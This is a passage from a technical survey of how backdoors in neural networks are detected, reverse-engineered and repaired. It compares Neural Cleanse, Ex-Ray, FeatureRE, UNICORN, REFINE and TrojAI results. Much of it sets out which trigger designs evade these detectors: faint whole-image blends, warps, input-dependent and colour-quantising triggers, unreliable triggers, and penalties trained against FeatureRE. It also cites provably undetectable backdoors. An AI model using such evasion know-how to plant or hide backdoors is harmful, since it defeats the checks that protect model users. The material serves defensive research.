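| ABS, ImageNet | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 71% → 100% | 71% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 180 → 127 of 276 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 48% → 73% | 67% |

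Ex-Ray removed at least three quarters of the false alarms in every row, but it also discarded real triggers. The result is clearly useful with ABS. With Neural Cleanse, more than half of the backdoors went undetected after the check, and accuracy was only slightly higher than it would be if every model were called clean. Ex-Ray can't recover a backdoor that the search missed, so Liu and colleagues recommend tuning the search to miss as few as possible. The check takes only about 12 seconds per trigger.

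It also lets the inspector look for bigger triggers. The planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. But when Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A size limit alone therefore can't separate natural triggers from planted ones.

Ex-Ray makes two kinds of mistake. If two classes are almost identical, nearly any disturbance flips the prediction, so the recovered trigger doesn't resemble the difference between the classes and Ex-Ray wrongly reports it as planted. It makes the opposite mistake when a planted trigger resembles a feature of the target class. In one backdoored model, the two signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural and the model as clean.

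That was a coincidence, but an attacker could arrange it by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. Liu and colleagues tried a more elaborate version, training a model so that images with the trigger produced the same internal values as real images of the target class. Ex-Ray still flagged the model, but at the attack's strongest usable setting it also flagged 65% of the 20 clean models, so a flag was weak evidence of a backdoor. That setting lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with the weakest setting.

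### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

Liu and colleagues argue that backdoor detectors should distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Natural triggers are to some extent inevitable, they say, and a supplier who trained a model honestly shouldn't be blamed because two kinds of bird look alike. They compare backdoor detectors to virus scanners, which nobody would use if they constantly flagged harmless files. A customer who knows about a natural trigger can keep using the model with care, but should discard a sabotaged model.

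Tao and colleagues disagree, because an attacker can exploit either kind. Someone with a copy of the model and a few images can compute a natural trigger, print it and use it without touching the training data. A natural trigger that is smaller than a typical planted one is also harder to notice. Wang and colleagues took a similar view of the clean classes that their outlier test flagged.

Whether a natural trigger counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the inspection. It is a false alarm if the customer wants to know whether the supplier, or someone with access to the supplier's systems, tampered with the model, but a correct finding if the customer wants to know whether a stranger with a sticker can fool it. An inspection report should therefore give both the trigger's success rate and the evidence about its origin.

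The origin also affects the remedy. Replacing a sabotaged model with one from an honest supplier removes the backdoor, but replacing a model that has a natural trigger may do nothing, because another model trained on the same data will often respond to the same patch. Better training data would help more. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate sports fields with schools. Someone could disguise a military base as a school by building a football pitch on it, and this would keep working until the model was trained on enough images of bases with pitches.

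### Repairing a model with the recovered trigger

Wang and colleagues also tested three ways of using a recovered trigger to make the model safe. The results provide another check on the trigger, because a repair based on the wrong pattern may leave the backdoor working.

The simplest defense is a filter that leaves the model unchanged. It measures the average activation of the 1% of neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, and rejects any input that pushes this average too high. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, the filter missed fewer than 2% of inputs carrying the planted trigger in each of the BadNets models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models, where the recovered trigger's activations matched the planted trigger's less well. Rejecting one clean input in twenty is also a serious drawback for many applications.

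Pruning removes the backdoor's neurons by setting their output to zero. The inspector starts with those that respond most to the recovered trigger and stops when that trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign model, the inspector had to remove about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. Although 1% had been enough to run the backdoor, lower-ranked neurons could still run it after the top ones were gone. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero and accuracy fell by five percentage points. In the YouTube Face model, whose second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, accuracy dropped from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning an earlier layer worked better: in all four BadNets models, it brought the attack success rate below 1% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

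After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in the Trojan Square model, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. An inspector who doesn't have the planted trigger could measure only the first rate and might well conclude that the model was repaired.

The third method retrains the model on images that carry the recovered trigger but have their correct labels. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these images, and trained for one pass. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger, and training determines which weights change. For comparison, they also retrained with the planted trigger and with clean images only. The table gives the success rate of the planted trigger in each case.

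| Model | Before repair | Recovered trigger | Planted trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining with the recovered trigger brought the attack success rate below 7% in all six models. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, in the traffic sign model. The Trojan models became more accurate, because the original attack had lowered their accuracy.

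The method's success on Trojan Square is weak evidence that a poorly matched trigger is good enough for retraining. In the Trojan models, retraining on clean images without any trigger removed most or all of the backdoor (last column), so we can learn little from their results about the quality of the recovered trigger. In the BadNets models, retraining did need a trigger, but the recovered trigger resembled the planted one. None of the six models tests the difficult case, in which the backdoor survives retraining on clean images and the recovered trigger is wrong.

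Retraining can also miss other triggers for the same class. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, each a white square in a different position, and all with the same target class. One search found only one of them. After three rounds of searching and retraining, each of the nine worked on fewer than 5% of images. An inspector should therefore repeat the search after each retraining.

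The change in trigger size after retraining is another hint about whether a trigger was planted or natural. Liu and colleagues retrained five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models against the triggers found in them, then searched again. The average planted trigger grew from 19 to 97 pixels, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. The average natural trigger grew from 26 to only 60 pixels, and accuracy fell by nearly three points. Retraining can remove a planted trigger with little loss of accuracy because the model doesn't otherwise use it, while a natural trigger consists of features the model needs. The experiment covered only ten models, so the difference is a tendency that can't yet serve as a test.

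Repair sometimes works on natural triggers, though. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model against new patches they computed throughout training. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. Pictures with one half replaced still fooled the model every time. An inspector can therefore try to repair a model without first determining whether somebody planted the patch. When Wang and colleagues retrained two models against classes they had flagged by mistake, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

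### When the recovered trigger is wrong

The critique in *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case missing from the 2019 experiments. It examines defences that clean a model's inputs without changing the model. Such a defence recovers a trigger, then uses it to train a second network that removes the trigger from each image before classification.

If the recovered trigger is wrong, the second network learns to remove the wrong pattern. Chen and colleagues warn about "pseudo-triggers", patterns that exploit the model's ordinary sensitivity to small changes, much as natural triggers do. A network trained on a pseudo-trigger may damage useful parts of the image and leave the real trigger in place.

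Neural Cleanse and two later search methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, were tested against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class version of ImageNet. The table gives the remaining attack success rate for two of the attacks, a small patch and a pattern blended faintly into the whole image. The last column counts how many of the 14 attack-dataset combinations still had a success rate above 10%.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blended | ImageNet, patch | ImageNet, blended | Above 10% |
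|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 37% | 89% | 62% | 97% | 11 of 14 |
| UNICORN | 23% | 53% | 89% | 98% | 10 of 14 |
| BTI-DBF | 6% | 62% | 6% | 98% | 7 of 14 |
| REFINE | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0 of 14 |

BTI-DBF shows the problem most clearly. On CIFAR-10, it recovered the patch trigger well, and cleaning the images almost stopped the attack. For the blended trigger, it recovered a pattern that looked very different from the planted one, and the attack still worked most of the time after cleaning.

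These figures are consistent with the success of retraining in 2019, because cleaning an input is a different task from changing the model's weights. Cleaning probably requires a closer match between the recovered trigger and the planted one, since the second network has to recognise the planted trigger itself. But both repairs depend on how well the recovered trigger represents the backdoor, which the inspector can't measure directly.

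REFINE doesn't need a recovered trigger. It shuffles the class labels, so that the model's output "dog" might now stand for "ship", and trains a network to redraw every image so that the unchanged model gives the right answer under the new labels. This forces the network to change each image so much that it usually destroys the trigger. The attack success rate stayed below 3% in all 14 combinations.

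Several repair methods from TrojAI also avoid the recovered trigger. One of them, called selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small set of correctly labelled images. To compare such methods, the programme used a score that Reese and colleagues define as

score = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀,

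where A is the attack success rate, C is the accuracy on clean inputs, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the repair. For a model that was clean to begin with, only the accuracy ratio counts, so the score also penalises repairs that damage honest models. By this measure, the 2019 retraining of the traffic-sign model would score 0.96. In TrojAI's repair round for image classifiers, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A network that had learned from examples of backdoored models how to correct their inner activations did much better, but the planted triggers still worked 7% of the time.

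Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. It is encouraging if a new search finds no small trigger, but that search can miss whatever the first one missed. In the pruned Trojan Square model, the attacker's trigger still worked, and the search had never found it.

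## Triggers that the search misses

Even repeated searches miss some backdoors because their triggers break an assumption behind the size test. Either no small overlay exists, or the one the search finds no longer stands out. According to Reese and colleagues, the two most important assumptions are that the trigger is consistent from one input to the next and that it is small.

The trigger's shape and colours matter much less. Wang and colleagues replaced the white square in their digit model, traffic-sign model and two face models with a square of randomly coloured pixels, and the test flagged all four. The test also worked as expected when they used triangles and checkerboards as triggers on traffic signs.

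### Large patches

If the trigger is large, δ(all → t) can be as large as for an honest class. To see when this happens, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on their 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs in steps, from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The recovered trigger grew with the planted one. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the recovered trigger was about as large as those of the honest classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

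The limit was similar for handwritten digits, at 18% of the image, but much higher for the YouTube Face model, at 39%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. The face model has to tell 1,283 people apart, so making every picture look like one particular person takes a larger overlay, and a larger trigger can still be detected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic-sign model has four times as many classes as the digit model and almost the same limit. The content of the images presumably matters too.

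These limits are for the planted trigger, while the test measures the recovered one. In the example model that comes with Wang's code, the test flags a traffic-sign class only if its recovered trigger is smaller than about 38, but a 14-by-14 square has 196 pixels. If the clean classes in the two experiments were similar, the search must have found overlays much smaller than the planted squares. That is plausible, since the trigger recovered from the PubFig model was less than a third the size of the planted square. If so, 14 by 14 is not a general limit for traffic signs, because a model that responds to a small part of a large patch is easier to catch than one that needs the whole patch.

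Wang and colleagues point out that a person would notice a patch covering a fifth of the picture, but this offers little protection when nobody looks at the images the classifier processes.

### Faint triggers that cover the whole image

Trigger size is the sum of the mask's values, so a faint trigger can cover the whole image and still be small. The table lists the size of several overlays on a 32-by-32 image (1,024 pixels) and the most each can change a colour value on the scale from 0 to 255.

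| Overlay | Mask value | Trigger size | Largest colour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 patch | 1 | 16 | 255 |
| Whole image | 0.02 | 20 | 5 |
| Whole image | 0.04 | 41 | 10 |
| Whole image | 0.1 | 102 | 26 |
| Whole image | 0.2 | 205 | 51 |

At 2% strength, an overlay on every pixel has a total mask value only slightly larger than the small patch's, and the test would flag it in the example traffic-sign model. At 10%, the total is larger than 64, the median for that model's classes. The total reaches the cutoff of 38 at about 3.7% strength, which is a mask value of 0.037 at each pixel.

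However, the search may need a smaller mask than these sizes suggest, because it penalises the size of the mask but not the choice of colours. Suppose the attacker's pattern differs from the image by 50 on a typical pixel and has a strength of 0.2. It then changes the pixel by 0.2 × 50 = 10. The search can choose a more extreme colour that differs by 200 and get the same change with a mask value of 0.05. Over the whole image, this reduces the mask size from 205 to 51. The search can reduce it further by leaving out pixels that the model hardly responds to.

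Faintness can therefore offset area, at least on paper. Whether it does so in a trained network is a question for experiments.

### Five kinds of trigger compared

In the most useful comparison, Xu and colleagues tested their detector BAN against older methods in 2024. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and 20 backdoored models for each combination of three network designs and five triggers. The triggers change the input as follows.

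- The patch overwrites a block of 3 by 3 pixels.
- The blended trigger mixes random noise into the whole image at a strength of 20%.
- The warp bends the image slightly and smoothly, which moves its contents without adding anything.
- The input-dependent trigger adds a different pattern to each image.
- The colour-quantising trigger rounds the colours to fewer levels and uses dithering, a fine scatter of neighbouring shades, to make the rounding hard to see.

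Neural Cleanse and TABOR, its successor with extra penalties, each searched using 1% of the training set, or about 500 images. Each cell below gives the number of models flagged out of 20, first by Neural Cleanse and then by TABOR. The last column is a further test on traffic signs with Neural Cleanse alone.

| Trigger | ResNet18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | Traffic signs, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
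| Patch | 20 / 20 | 18 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 20 |
| Blended | 20 / 20 | 19 / 19 | 20 / 20 | – |
| Warp | 11 / 8 | 10 / 9 | 13 / 10 | 8 |
| Input-dependent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Colour-quantising | 0 / 1 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 13 |
| No backdoor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – |

The missed backdoors were effective. Xu and colleagues give attack success rates for CIFAR-10 ResNet18 models with one target class, and in those models all five triggers worked on more than 97% of images. TABOR's additional penalties didn't help either, which is understandable because its designers had compact stickers in mind.

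Surprisingly, Neural Cleanse caught 59 of the 60 models with the blended trigger. That trigger has a size of about 205 by the arithmetic above, and Qiu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a transparent overlay on the whole image trivially defeats many defences, including Neural Cleanse. The search must have found smaller overlays that activate the same backdoor, perhaps through the savings in size described above. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of 20 models whose trigger was a cartoon picture blended into the image at 20%.

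The blended trigger covers every pixel but is the same for all images. The input-dependent trigger changes from image to image, and Neural Cleanse missed it every time. This suggests that a trigger is harder to find when it varies between images than when it is fixed but spread over the whole image. That is an inference from a few triggers, since Xu and colleagues didn't vary spread and consistency separately.

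The tests in *CLIP-Inspector* are evidence against extending this to all spread-out triggers. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing in those tests. One of the four triggers was a fixed pattern that changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, and another was a blended picture. Both are fixed and spread out, so by the reasoning above the search should have had a chance of finding them.

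Image size may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fully explain the failure, because honest classes also need larger overlays in larger images. CLIP uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, so changing every colour value by 4 needs a mask of size at least 4/255 × 50,176, or 787. The white square in the PubFig model, whose images are the same size, needs only 576. *CLIP-Inspector* attributes the failure to the penalty on the mask's sum, which makes the search concentrate on a few pixels with extreme colours that can't reproduce a faint pattern. The same penalty did no harm on CIFAR-10, though, where the search could flag the model without reproducing the pattern.

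The models are also unusual because the backdoor is in a small network added to CLIP, and some of the backdoors hardly worked. On ImageNet, the attack success rate averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so at least one trigger must have failed on most images. For now, the inference is best supported for small images and ordinary classifiers.

The search may flag a backdoored model but find the wrong trigger pattern, as the experiments on cleaning inputs showed for blended triggers. This is a problem for an inspector who wants to repair the model rather than just reject it.

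### Triggers without a fixed pattern

The search looks for one small change that works on all images. If the trigger is input-dependent, there may be no such change, even when the trigger is tiny on each image.

A backdoor in a classifier of 100-pixel images might respond to one bright pixel whose position depends on the rest of the picture. The attacker changes only one pixel per image, but a single overlay for all images has to brighten every position that serves as the trigger for some image, which could be all 100. In that case, the target class's overlay would be as large as those of other classes or larger, so its size would not reveal the backdoor.

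For this to work, the model must also ignore bright pixels in the wrong positions. If it responded to any bright pixel, the attacker's trigger for one image would work on all the others, and the search would return a trigger of size 1. Xu and colleagues mention that the designers of the input-dependent trigger in the comparison tested whether the trigger for one image worked on another. The search fails because each image needs its own trigger, and merely using different triggers for different images would not be enough.

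Colour quantising applies the same rule to every picture but changes each one differently. Suppose it rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel with a value of 70 becomes 64 and one with a value of 90 becomes 96, so the same pixel can get darker in one picture and lighter in another. An overlay can't imitate this, because it pulls a pixel towards the same colour in every picture. A warp's effect also depends on the picture. It moves edges wherever they occur and has no visible effect on a plain blue sky.

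Neural Cleanse still caught some of these models because the search can succeed by finding any small overlay that leads to the target class, even if it isn't the planted trigger. Training on warped or quantised images apparently sometimes leaves the model with a weakness that a fixed pattern can also exploit. Whether it does depends on the network and the data. With the same ResNet18 design and colour-quantising trigger, Neural Cleanse flagged none of 20 CIFAR-10 models but 13 of 20 traffic-sign models. On CIFAR-10, changing the design to VGG16 raised the count from 0 to 9.

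One experiment isn't enough to tell whether the search catches a given kind of trigger. Only the input-dependent trigger gave the same result in every experiment, and the search detected it in none of the 80 models. Later methods search for the rule that changes the image, or for its effect on the network's internal values, and catch many more of these backdoors.

How much this gap matters depends on how the attacker can reach the model. Reese and colleagues expect most triggers for object detectors to be patches, because an attacker can attach a patch to a physical object, while a trigger that affects the whole image requires changing the entire scene. An attacker who can edit image files before the model receives them, for example when uploading them to a website, can easily warp or quantise the whole image.

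### Triggers for one source class

A trigger that works on only one source class puts no bound on δ(all → t). In a ten-class model with equally many images per class, the source class makes up one ninth of the images outside the target class, so even a trigger that always works on that class flips only 11% of the images in the search. To reach 99%, the overlay also has to flip images from the other eight classes without the backdoor's help, which takes about as large a change as in a model without a backdoor.

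A lower success threshold helps only if the trigger works on many source classes. If the threshold is 50%, a trigger that works on five of the nine classes would meet it on its own by flipping 56% of the images, but one that works on four would flip only 44%.

The remedy is the pairwise search described earlier, which uses only images from the source class. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for one pair of digits, and this search found it. The modified repair methods also worked. The experiment shows that the idea is sound, but it covers only one dataset, with 90 pairs.

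More classes mean more computation and more chances of a false alarm. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) explain in *UMD* that comparing pairs of classes is harder than comparing single classes because a clean model often has some pairs that are close together, but rarely has one class that is easy to reach from all the others. The search finds a small natural trigger for such a pair, and a test based only on trigger sizes then reports a backdoor.

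The number of comparisons makes this worse, because a model with 43 classes has 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs. If trigger sizes for pairs without a backdoor were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would flag about 41 of these pairs, compared with one class in the ordinary test. The inspector therefore needs a stricter threshold or further evidence about each suspicious pair. K-Arm uses the fact that natural triggers tend to work in both directions, while Xiang and colleagues check whether the trigger for one pair also works for other pairs.

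A backdoor intended for one source class sometimes affects other classes too. Xiang and colleagues report that their method, which relies on several class pairs sharing a trigger, also works when the attacker planted only one pair. They attribute this to the trigger's unintended effects on other classes, which they call "collateral damage". These effects can also help the ordinary search, because the trigger flips some of the classes that the overlay would otherwise have to flip by other means.

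The pairwise search is unlikely to help if the trigger also differs from image to image, because then there is no fixed pattern even within the source class. Xu and colleagues tested such a trigger, which worked only on images of one CIFAR-10 class. The ordinary versions of Neural Cleanse and TABOR each missed it in all 20 models, but this doesn't show how much a pairwise search would have helped.

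### Triggers that shift every class by one

The same trigger can also lead to a different target for each source class. In a common version, the trigger makes the model classify images of class 1 as class 2, images of class 2 as class 3, and so on, with images of the last class classified as class 1. The attacker can choose any target for each source class.

A backdoor can make every class a target, with the trigger working on only one source class for each. The ordinary search then needs a large overlay for every target class. Even if the search did find the trigger, no class would stand out, because all of them are targets. Xiang and colleagues conclude that methods built for one target class can't detect such backdoors.

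The attack works almost as well as one with a single target class. Xu and colleagues trained models of this type with the warp, the input-dependent trigger and the colour-quantising trigger. The models classified 85% to 92% of images with the trigger as the next class, and their accuracy on clean images was 93% to 94%. The success rate is slightly lower than with a single target class, probably because the model has to classify an image correctly before it can shift it to the next class. A repair based on FeatureRE, a search in feature space that assumes one target class, had almost no effect, and the triggers still worked on 84% to 92% of images.

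A pairwise search suits this case fairly well unless the model has very few classes. With K classes, the trigger makes K of the K(K − 1) pairs easy to flip, a share of 1/(K − 1). That is 10 of 90 pairs (11%) in a ten-class model and just over 2% in a 43-class model, so most pairs still provide ordinary sizes for comparison. In a three-class model, however, three of the six pairs are backdoored, so the median lies halfway between the two groups.

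If separate searches on the 10 suspicious pairs return similar triggers, the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. Natural triggers would normally depend on the classes in each pair, such as a beak for one pair and the symbol on a sign for another.

### Triggers that often fail

Most experiments use triggers that work nearly every time, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. If a trigger works on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Reese and colleagues mention that an unreliable backdoor could still be effective in a model that has many users or receives the trigger many times.

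A trigger that flips only some of the images is, in theory, harder to find. If it flips 30% of them and the search requires 99%, the trigger's size sets no upper limit on the change needed to flip the other 70%. But the search can sometimes strengthen a weak trigger. If the planted pattern pushes an image almost into the target class, a slightly stronger pattern may be enough to flip it. In the single-image experiments described earlier, SmoothInv found a change that worked far more often than the planted coloured square.

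Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI's detectors on backdoors with low success rates in two rounds of language models. The test team had already trained these models but left them out of the official tests because their backdoors weren't reliable enough. The detectors included methods other than trigger search, so the results are only indirect evidence about that method.

In a round on question answering, the measure of success was an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's. The official models had to score above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger. Most of the new models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Reese and colleagues ran every detector the teams submitted by March 2024, and the median loss in AUC from the official models to the new ones was less than 0.05. Detectors with a high AUC on the official models didn't lose noticeably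 more than the others, so they weren't simply specialised for reliable backdoors.

In a round on large language models, some detectors that were perfect on reliable triggers did much worse on less reliable ones. Every trigger in the official test had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.0. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the performance of these detectors varied widely, and the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, and some of their triggers may have been fairly reliable, since the test counted anything below 95% as low.

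A 2024 competition provides some evidence for images. Reese and colleagues describe it because one of TrojAI's test teams took part. Entrants received an ImageNet model with 16 backdoors, 12 of which were public, and tried to produce pictures from which people could recognise the triggers. The team's method, FEUD, runs a gradient search for a patch that makes the model predict the target class, then uses generative models to make the patch look more natural. For each backdoor, 100 survey participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives averages for the 12 public backdoors, four of each kind.

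| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a smiley | 95% | 59% |
| Texture applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin | 94% | 12.5% |
| Everyday object in the picture, such as a fork | 37% | 63% |

The objects were the least reliable triggers but as recognisable as the patches. The textures worked nearly every time, but participants did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. In this model, then, how recognisable a trigger was depended far more on its form than on its success rate. The comparison is limited because results within each group varied widely (3% for an apple and 88% for a sandwich) and the generative models may favour everyday objects. The entrants also knew the model had backdoors, so the competition measured how well they could recover a trigger, not whether they could detect a backdoor.

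A low success rate can also result from an imprecise search. Some models respond only to a trigger of nearly the right shape and colours, and a search that gets these slightly wrong returns a pattern that works only part of the time. Reese and colleagues report that for such models, ODSCAN, the method for object detectors, often recovers triggers that work on only 50% to 70% of images. Adversarial patches for clean detectors can also exceed 50%, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish backdoored detectors from clean ones. ODSCAN therefore also checks the detector's confidence.

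### Deep networks

The search can miss a trigger even when all of its assumptions hold. Qiu and colleagues used a white square or triangle that covered 3.5% of the image, about 36 pixels, and worked on images of every class. They planted it in four large networks with 19 to 152 layers, once for CIFAR-10 and once for traffic signs, and trained a clean model to compare with each. The trigger worked on more than 99% of images in all eight backdoored models.

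Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight cases, the 19-layer VGG19 network on CIFAR-10. In two cases, both on traffic signs, it flagged both models. In the other five, it flagged neither. The difference between the two models' anomaly indices tended to be smaller for deeper networks.

In the deeper networks, the recovered triggers looked less like the planted square or triangle and more like features of the target class. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks are harder to search because they compute more abstract features. The search seems to have settled on natural triggers and missed the smaller planted one.

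But depth can't be the whole explanation. Neural Cleanse caught 18 of 20 patches in Xu and colleagues' DenseNet121 models, which have more layers than the ResNet101 in which Qiu and colleagues' search failed. Xu and colleagues' patches were also smaller, at only nine pixels. The two experiments used different network designs, search programs and settings, and any of these differences may explain the different results. Qiu and colleagues also trained only one backdoored model for each combination, so some of their failures could be due to chance.

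The disagreement is a reason to check the search before trusting a negative result. An inspector could plant a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, in a copy of the suspect model and run the search on that copy. If the search misses the square, then finding no trigger in the original is not evidence that the original is clean. Neither study tried this, and success would show only that the search can find simple triggers in that network.

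These failures can all occur without an attacker trying to evade the size test, but Qiu and colleagues note that attackers can also train models specifically to defeat such checks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors, even with full access to the model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a related result for a restricted class of deep networks. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

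## Searching beyond pixel patches

The warp, the input-dependent trigger and the colour-quantising trigger change different pixels in different images, yet the model assigns all the altered images to the same class. The changes must therefore have a common effect somewhere between the pixels and the class scores. Since 2022, several methods have searched for a small, consistent change in feature space instead of in the image.

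### FeatureRE: a few inner values that decide the class

A trigger that works on every image has to override the rest of the image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) conclude that a few of the network's activations must take nearly the same values whenever the trigger is present, and that these activations force the target class whatever the others are. (Zhenting Wang is not the first author of *Neural Cleanse*.) They checked this on CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of trigger. In each model, they picked the 3% of neurons in a late layer that contributed most to the backdoor. The combined response of these neurons was similar for most images with the trigger, but not for clean ones.

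Their method, FeatureRE, cuts the network in two after the last convolutional layer. As in the description of Ex-Ray, g(x) stands for the inner values at the cut and h for the rest of the network. The search looks for two things at once. One is an image transformation F, itself a neural network that takes a picture and returns an altered one. The other is a mask M with a number between 0 and 1 for each inner value. For a class t, FeatureRE minimises

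ℓ( t, h( (1 − M) · g(x) + M · v ) ),

where v is the average of M · g(F(x)) over the clean images. In other words, the search transforms all the images, averages the inner values that the mask selects, and puts these averages into the inner values of an untransformed image. The rest of the network should then predict t.

Suppose there are five inner values and the mask selects the last two. A picture of a cat gives (3, 0, 1, 0, 0), and its transformed version gives (2, 1, 1, 5, 4). A transformed picture of a dog gives (1, 3, 0, 5.2, 4.2). Across the two transformed pictures, the last two values average 5.1 and 4.1. The search therefore changes the clean cat's values to (3, 0, 1, 5.1, 4.1) and tests whether the classifier then predicts the target class.

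Without further limits, F could simply redraw every cat as an aeroplane. FeatureRE therefore imposes three constraints.

- F(x) must resemble x. The mean squared difference between them, on normalised pixel values, may be at most 0.15.
- The transformed images must agree on the selected inner values. The standard deviation of M · g(F(x)) across images may be at most 0.25.
- The mask must be small, with at most 5% of the inner values. A ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10 has 8,192 values at this point, so the mask can select about 410.

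The second constraint replaces the fixed pixel pattern. F may change each picture differently, as a warp does, as long as the changes have the same effect on the selected inner values.

The program alternates between improving F and improving M for up to 400 rounds, adding a penalty only while a limit is exceeded. It flags a class if the substituted inner values send more than 80% of the images to that class. Because this rate is measured with the substituted values and not the transformed images, an inspector who wants a usable trigger should also run F(x) through the whole network and measure how often the trigger works.

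The 80% cut-off applies to each class separately, so detection doesn't require one class to stand out from the others. In a small test on backdoors that shift every class by one, FeatureRE flagged 9 of 10 backdoored models and 1 of 10 clean ones.

Zhenting Wang and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, with 20 clean models, 20 backdoored models for each kind of trigger, and ten clean images per class for the search. The table shows how many models each method flagged.

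| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour filter | 13 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-dependent | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| No backdoor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

FeatureRE did as well as K-Arm on patches and far better on everything else. Cutting the network at the ninth layer instead of the last convolutional layer lowered FeatureRE's share of correct verdicts from 95% to 87%, presumably because earlier layers don't yet separate the trigger's features from those of the picture.

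An attacker can try to prevent this separation. The researchers trained models with an extra penalty that mixed the trigger's features with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy was then only 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 87% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 94%.

### UNICORN: a space in which the trigger is simple

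The same group's next method keeps the mask and pattern from *Neural Cleanse* but first describes the image in a different way. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) define an image with a trigger as

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ ),

where φ converts the image into another description and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image as it is, this is the formula from *Neural Cleanse*.

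Blurring, an example not taken from the paper, shows why it helps to search in a representation other than pixels. A trigger that removes the finest detail from a picture changes every pixel by an amount that depends on its neighbours, so no fixed overlay can imitate it. But a picture can also be written as a sum of waves of different lengths, and the trigger sets the strength of the shortest waves to zero in every picture. A mask that selects those waves and a pattern of zero can therefore represent the trigger.

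An inspector doesn't know which description suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN learns it. Two networks, P and Q, stand in for φ and φ⁻¹, and the search adjusts them together with m and Δ to minimise

ℓ( t, f(x′) ), with x′ = Q( (1 − m) · P(x) + m · Δ ).

The search has four constraints. Q must undo P almost exactly when there is no trigger. The mask may cover at most 10% of the learned description. The altered image's similarity to the original must be at least 0.85 on a standard scale where 1 means identical. Finally, a few inner values must be enough to force the class, much as in FeatureRE. To test this, the search takes up to 10% of the inner values from an image with the trigger and the rest from a different clean image, and the model must still predict t.

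In one network design, the recovered triggers worked on 94% of images with that last constraint and on about 65% without it, averaged over eight kinds of trigger. Without the constraint, the search often produced a general distortion of the image that had little to do with the backdoor.

UNICORN flags a class if the trigger it recovers for that class works on more than 90% of images. In UNICORN's own test on CIFAR-10, it detected 19 of 20 models with patch triggers, 20 of 20 with colour filters and 18 of 20 with warps, and it wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. Neural Cleanse detected 19, 2 and 8 of the backdoored models, respectively. The test didn't include the input-dependent trigger.

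### BTI-DBF: start with what the model needs

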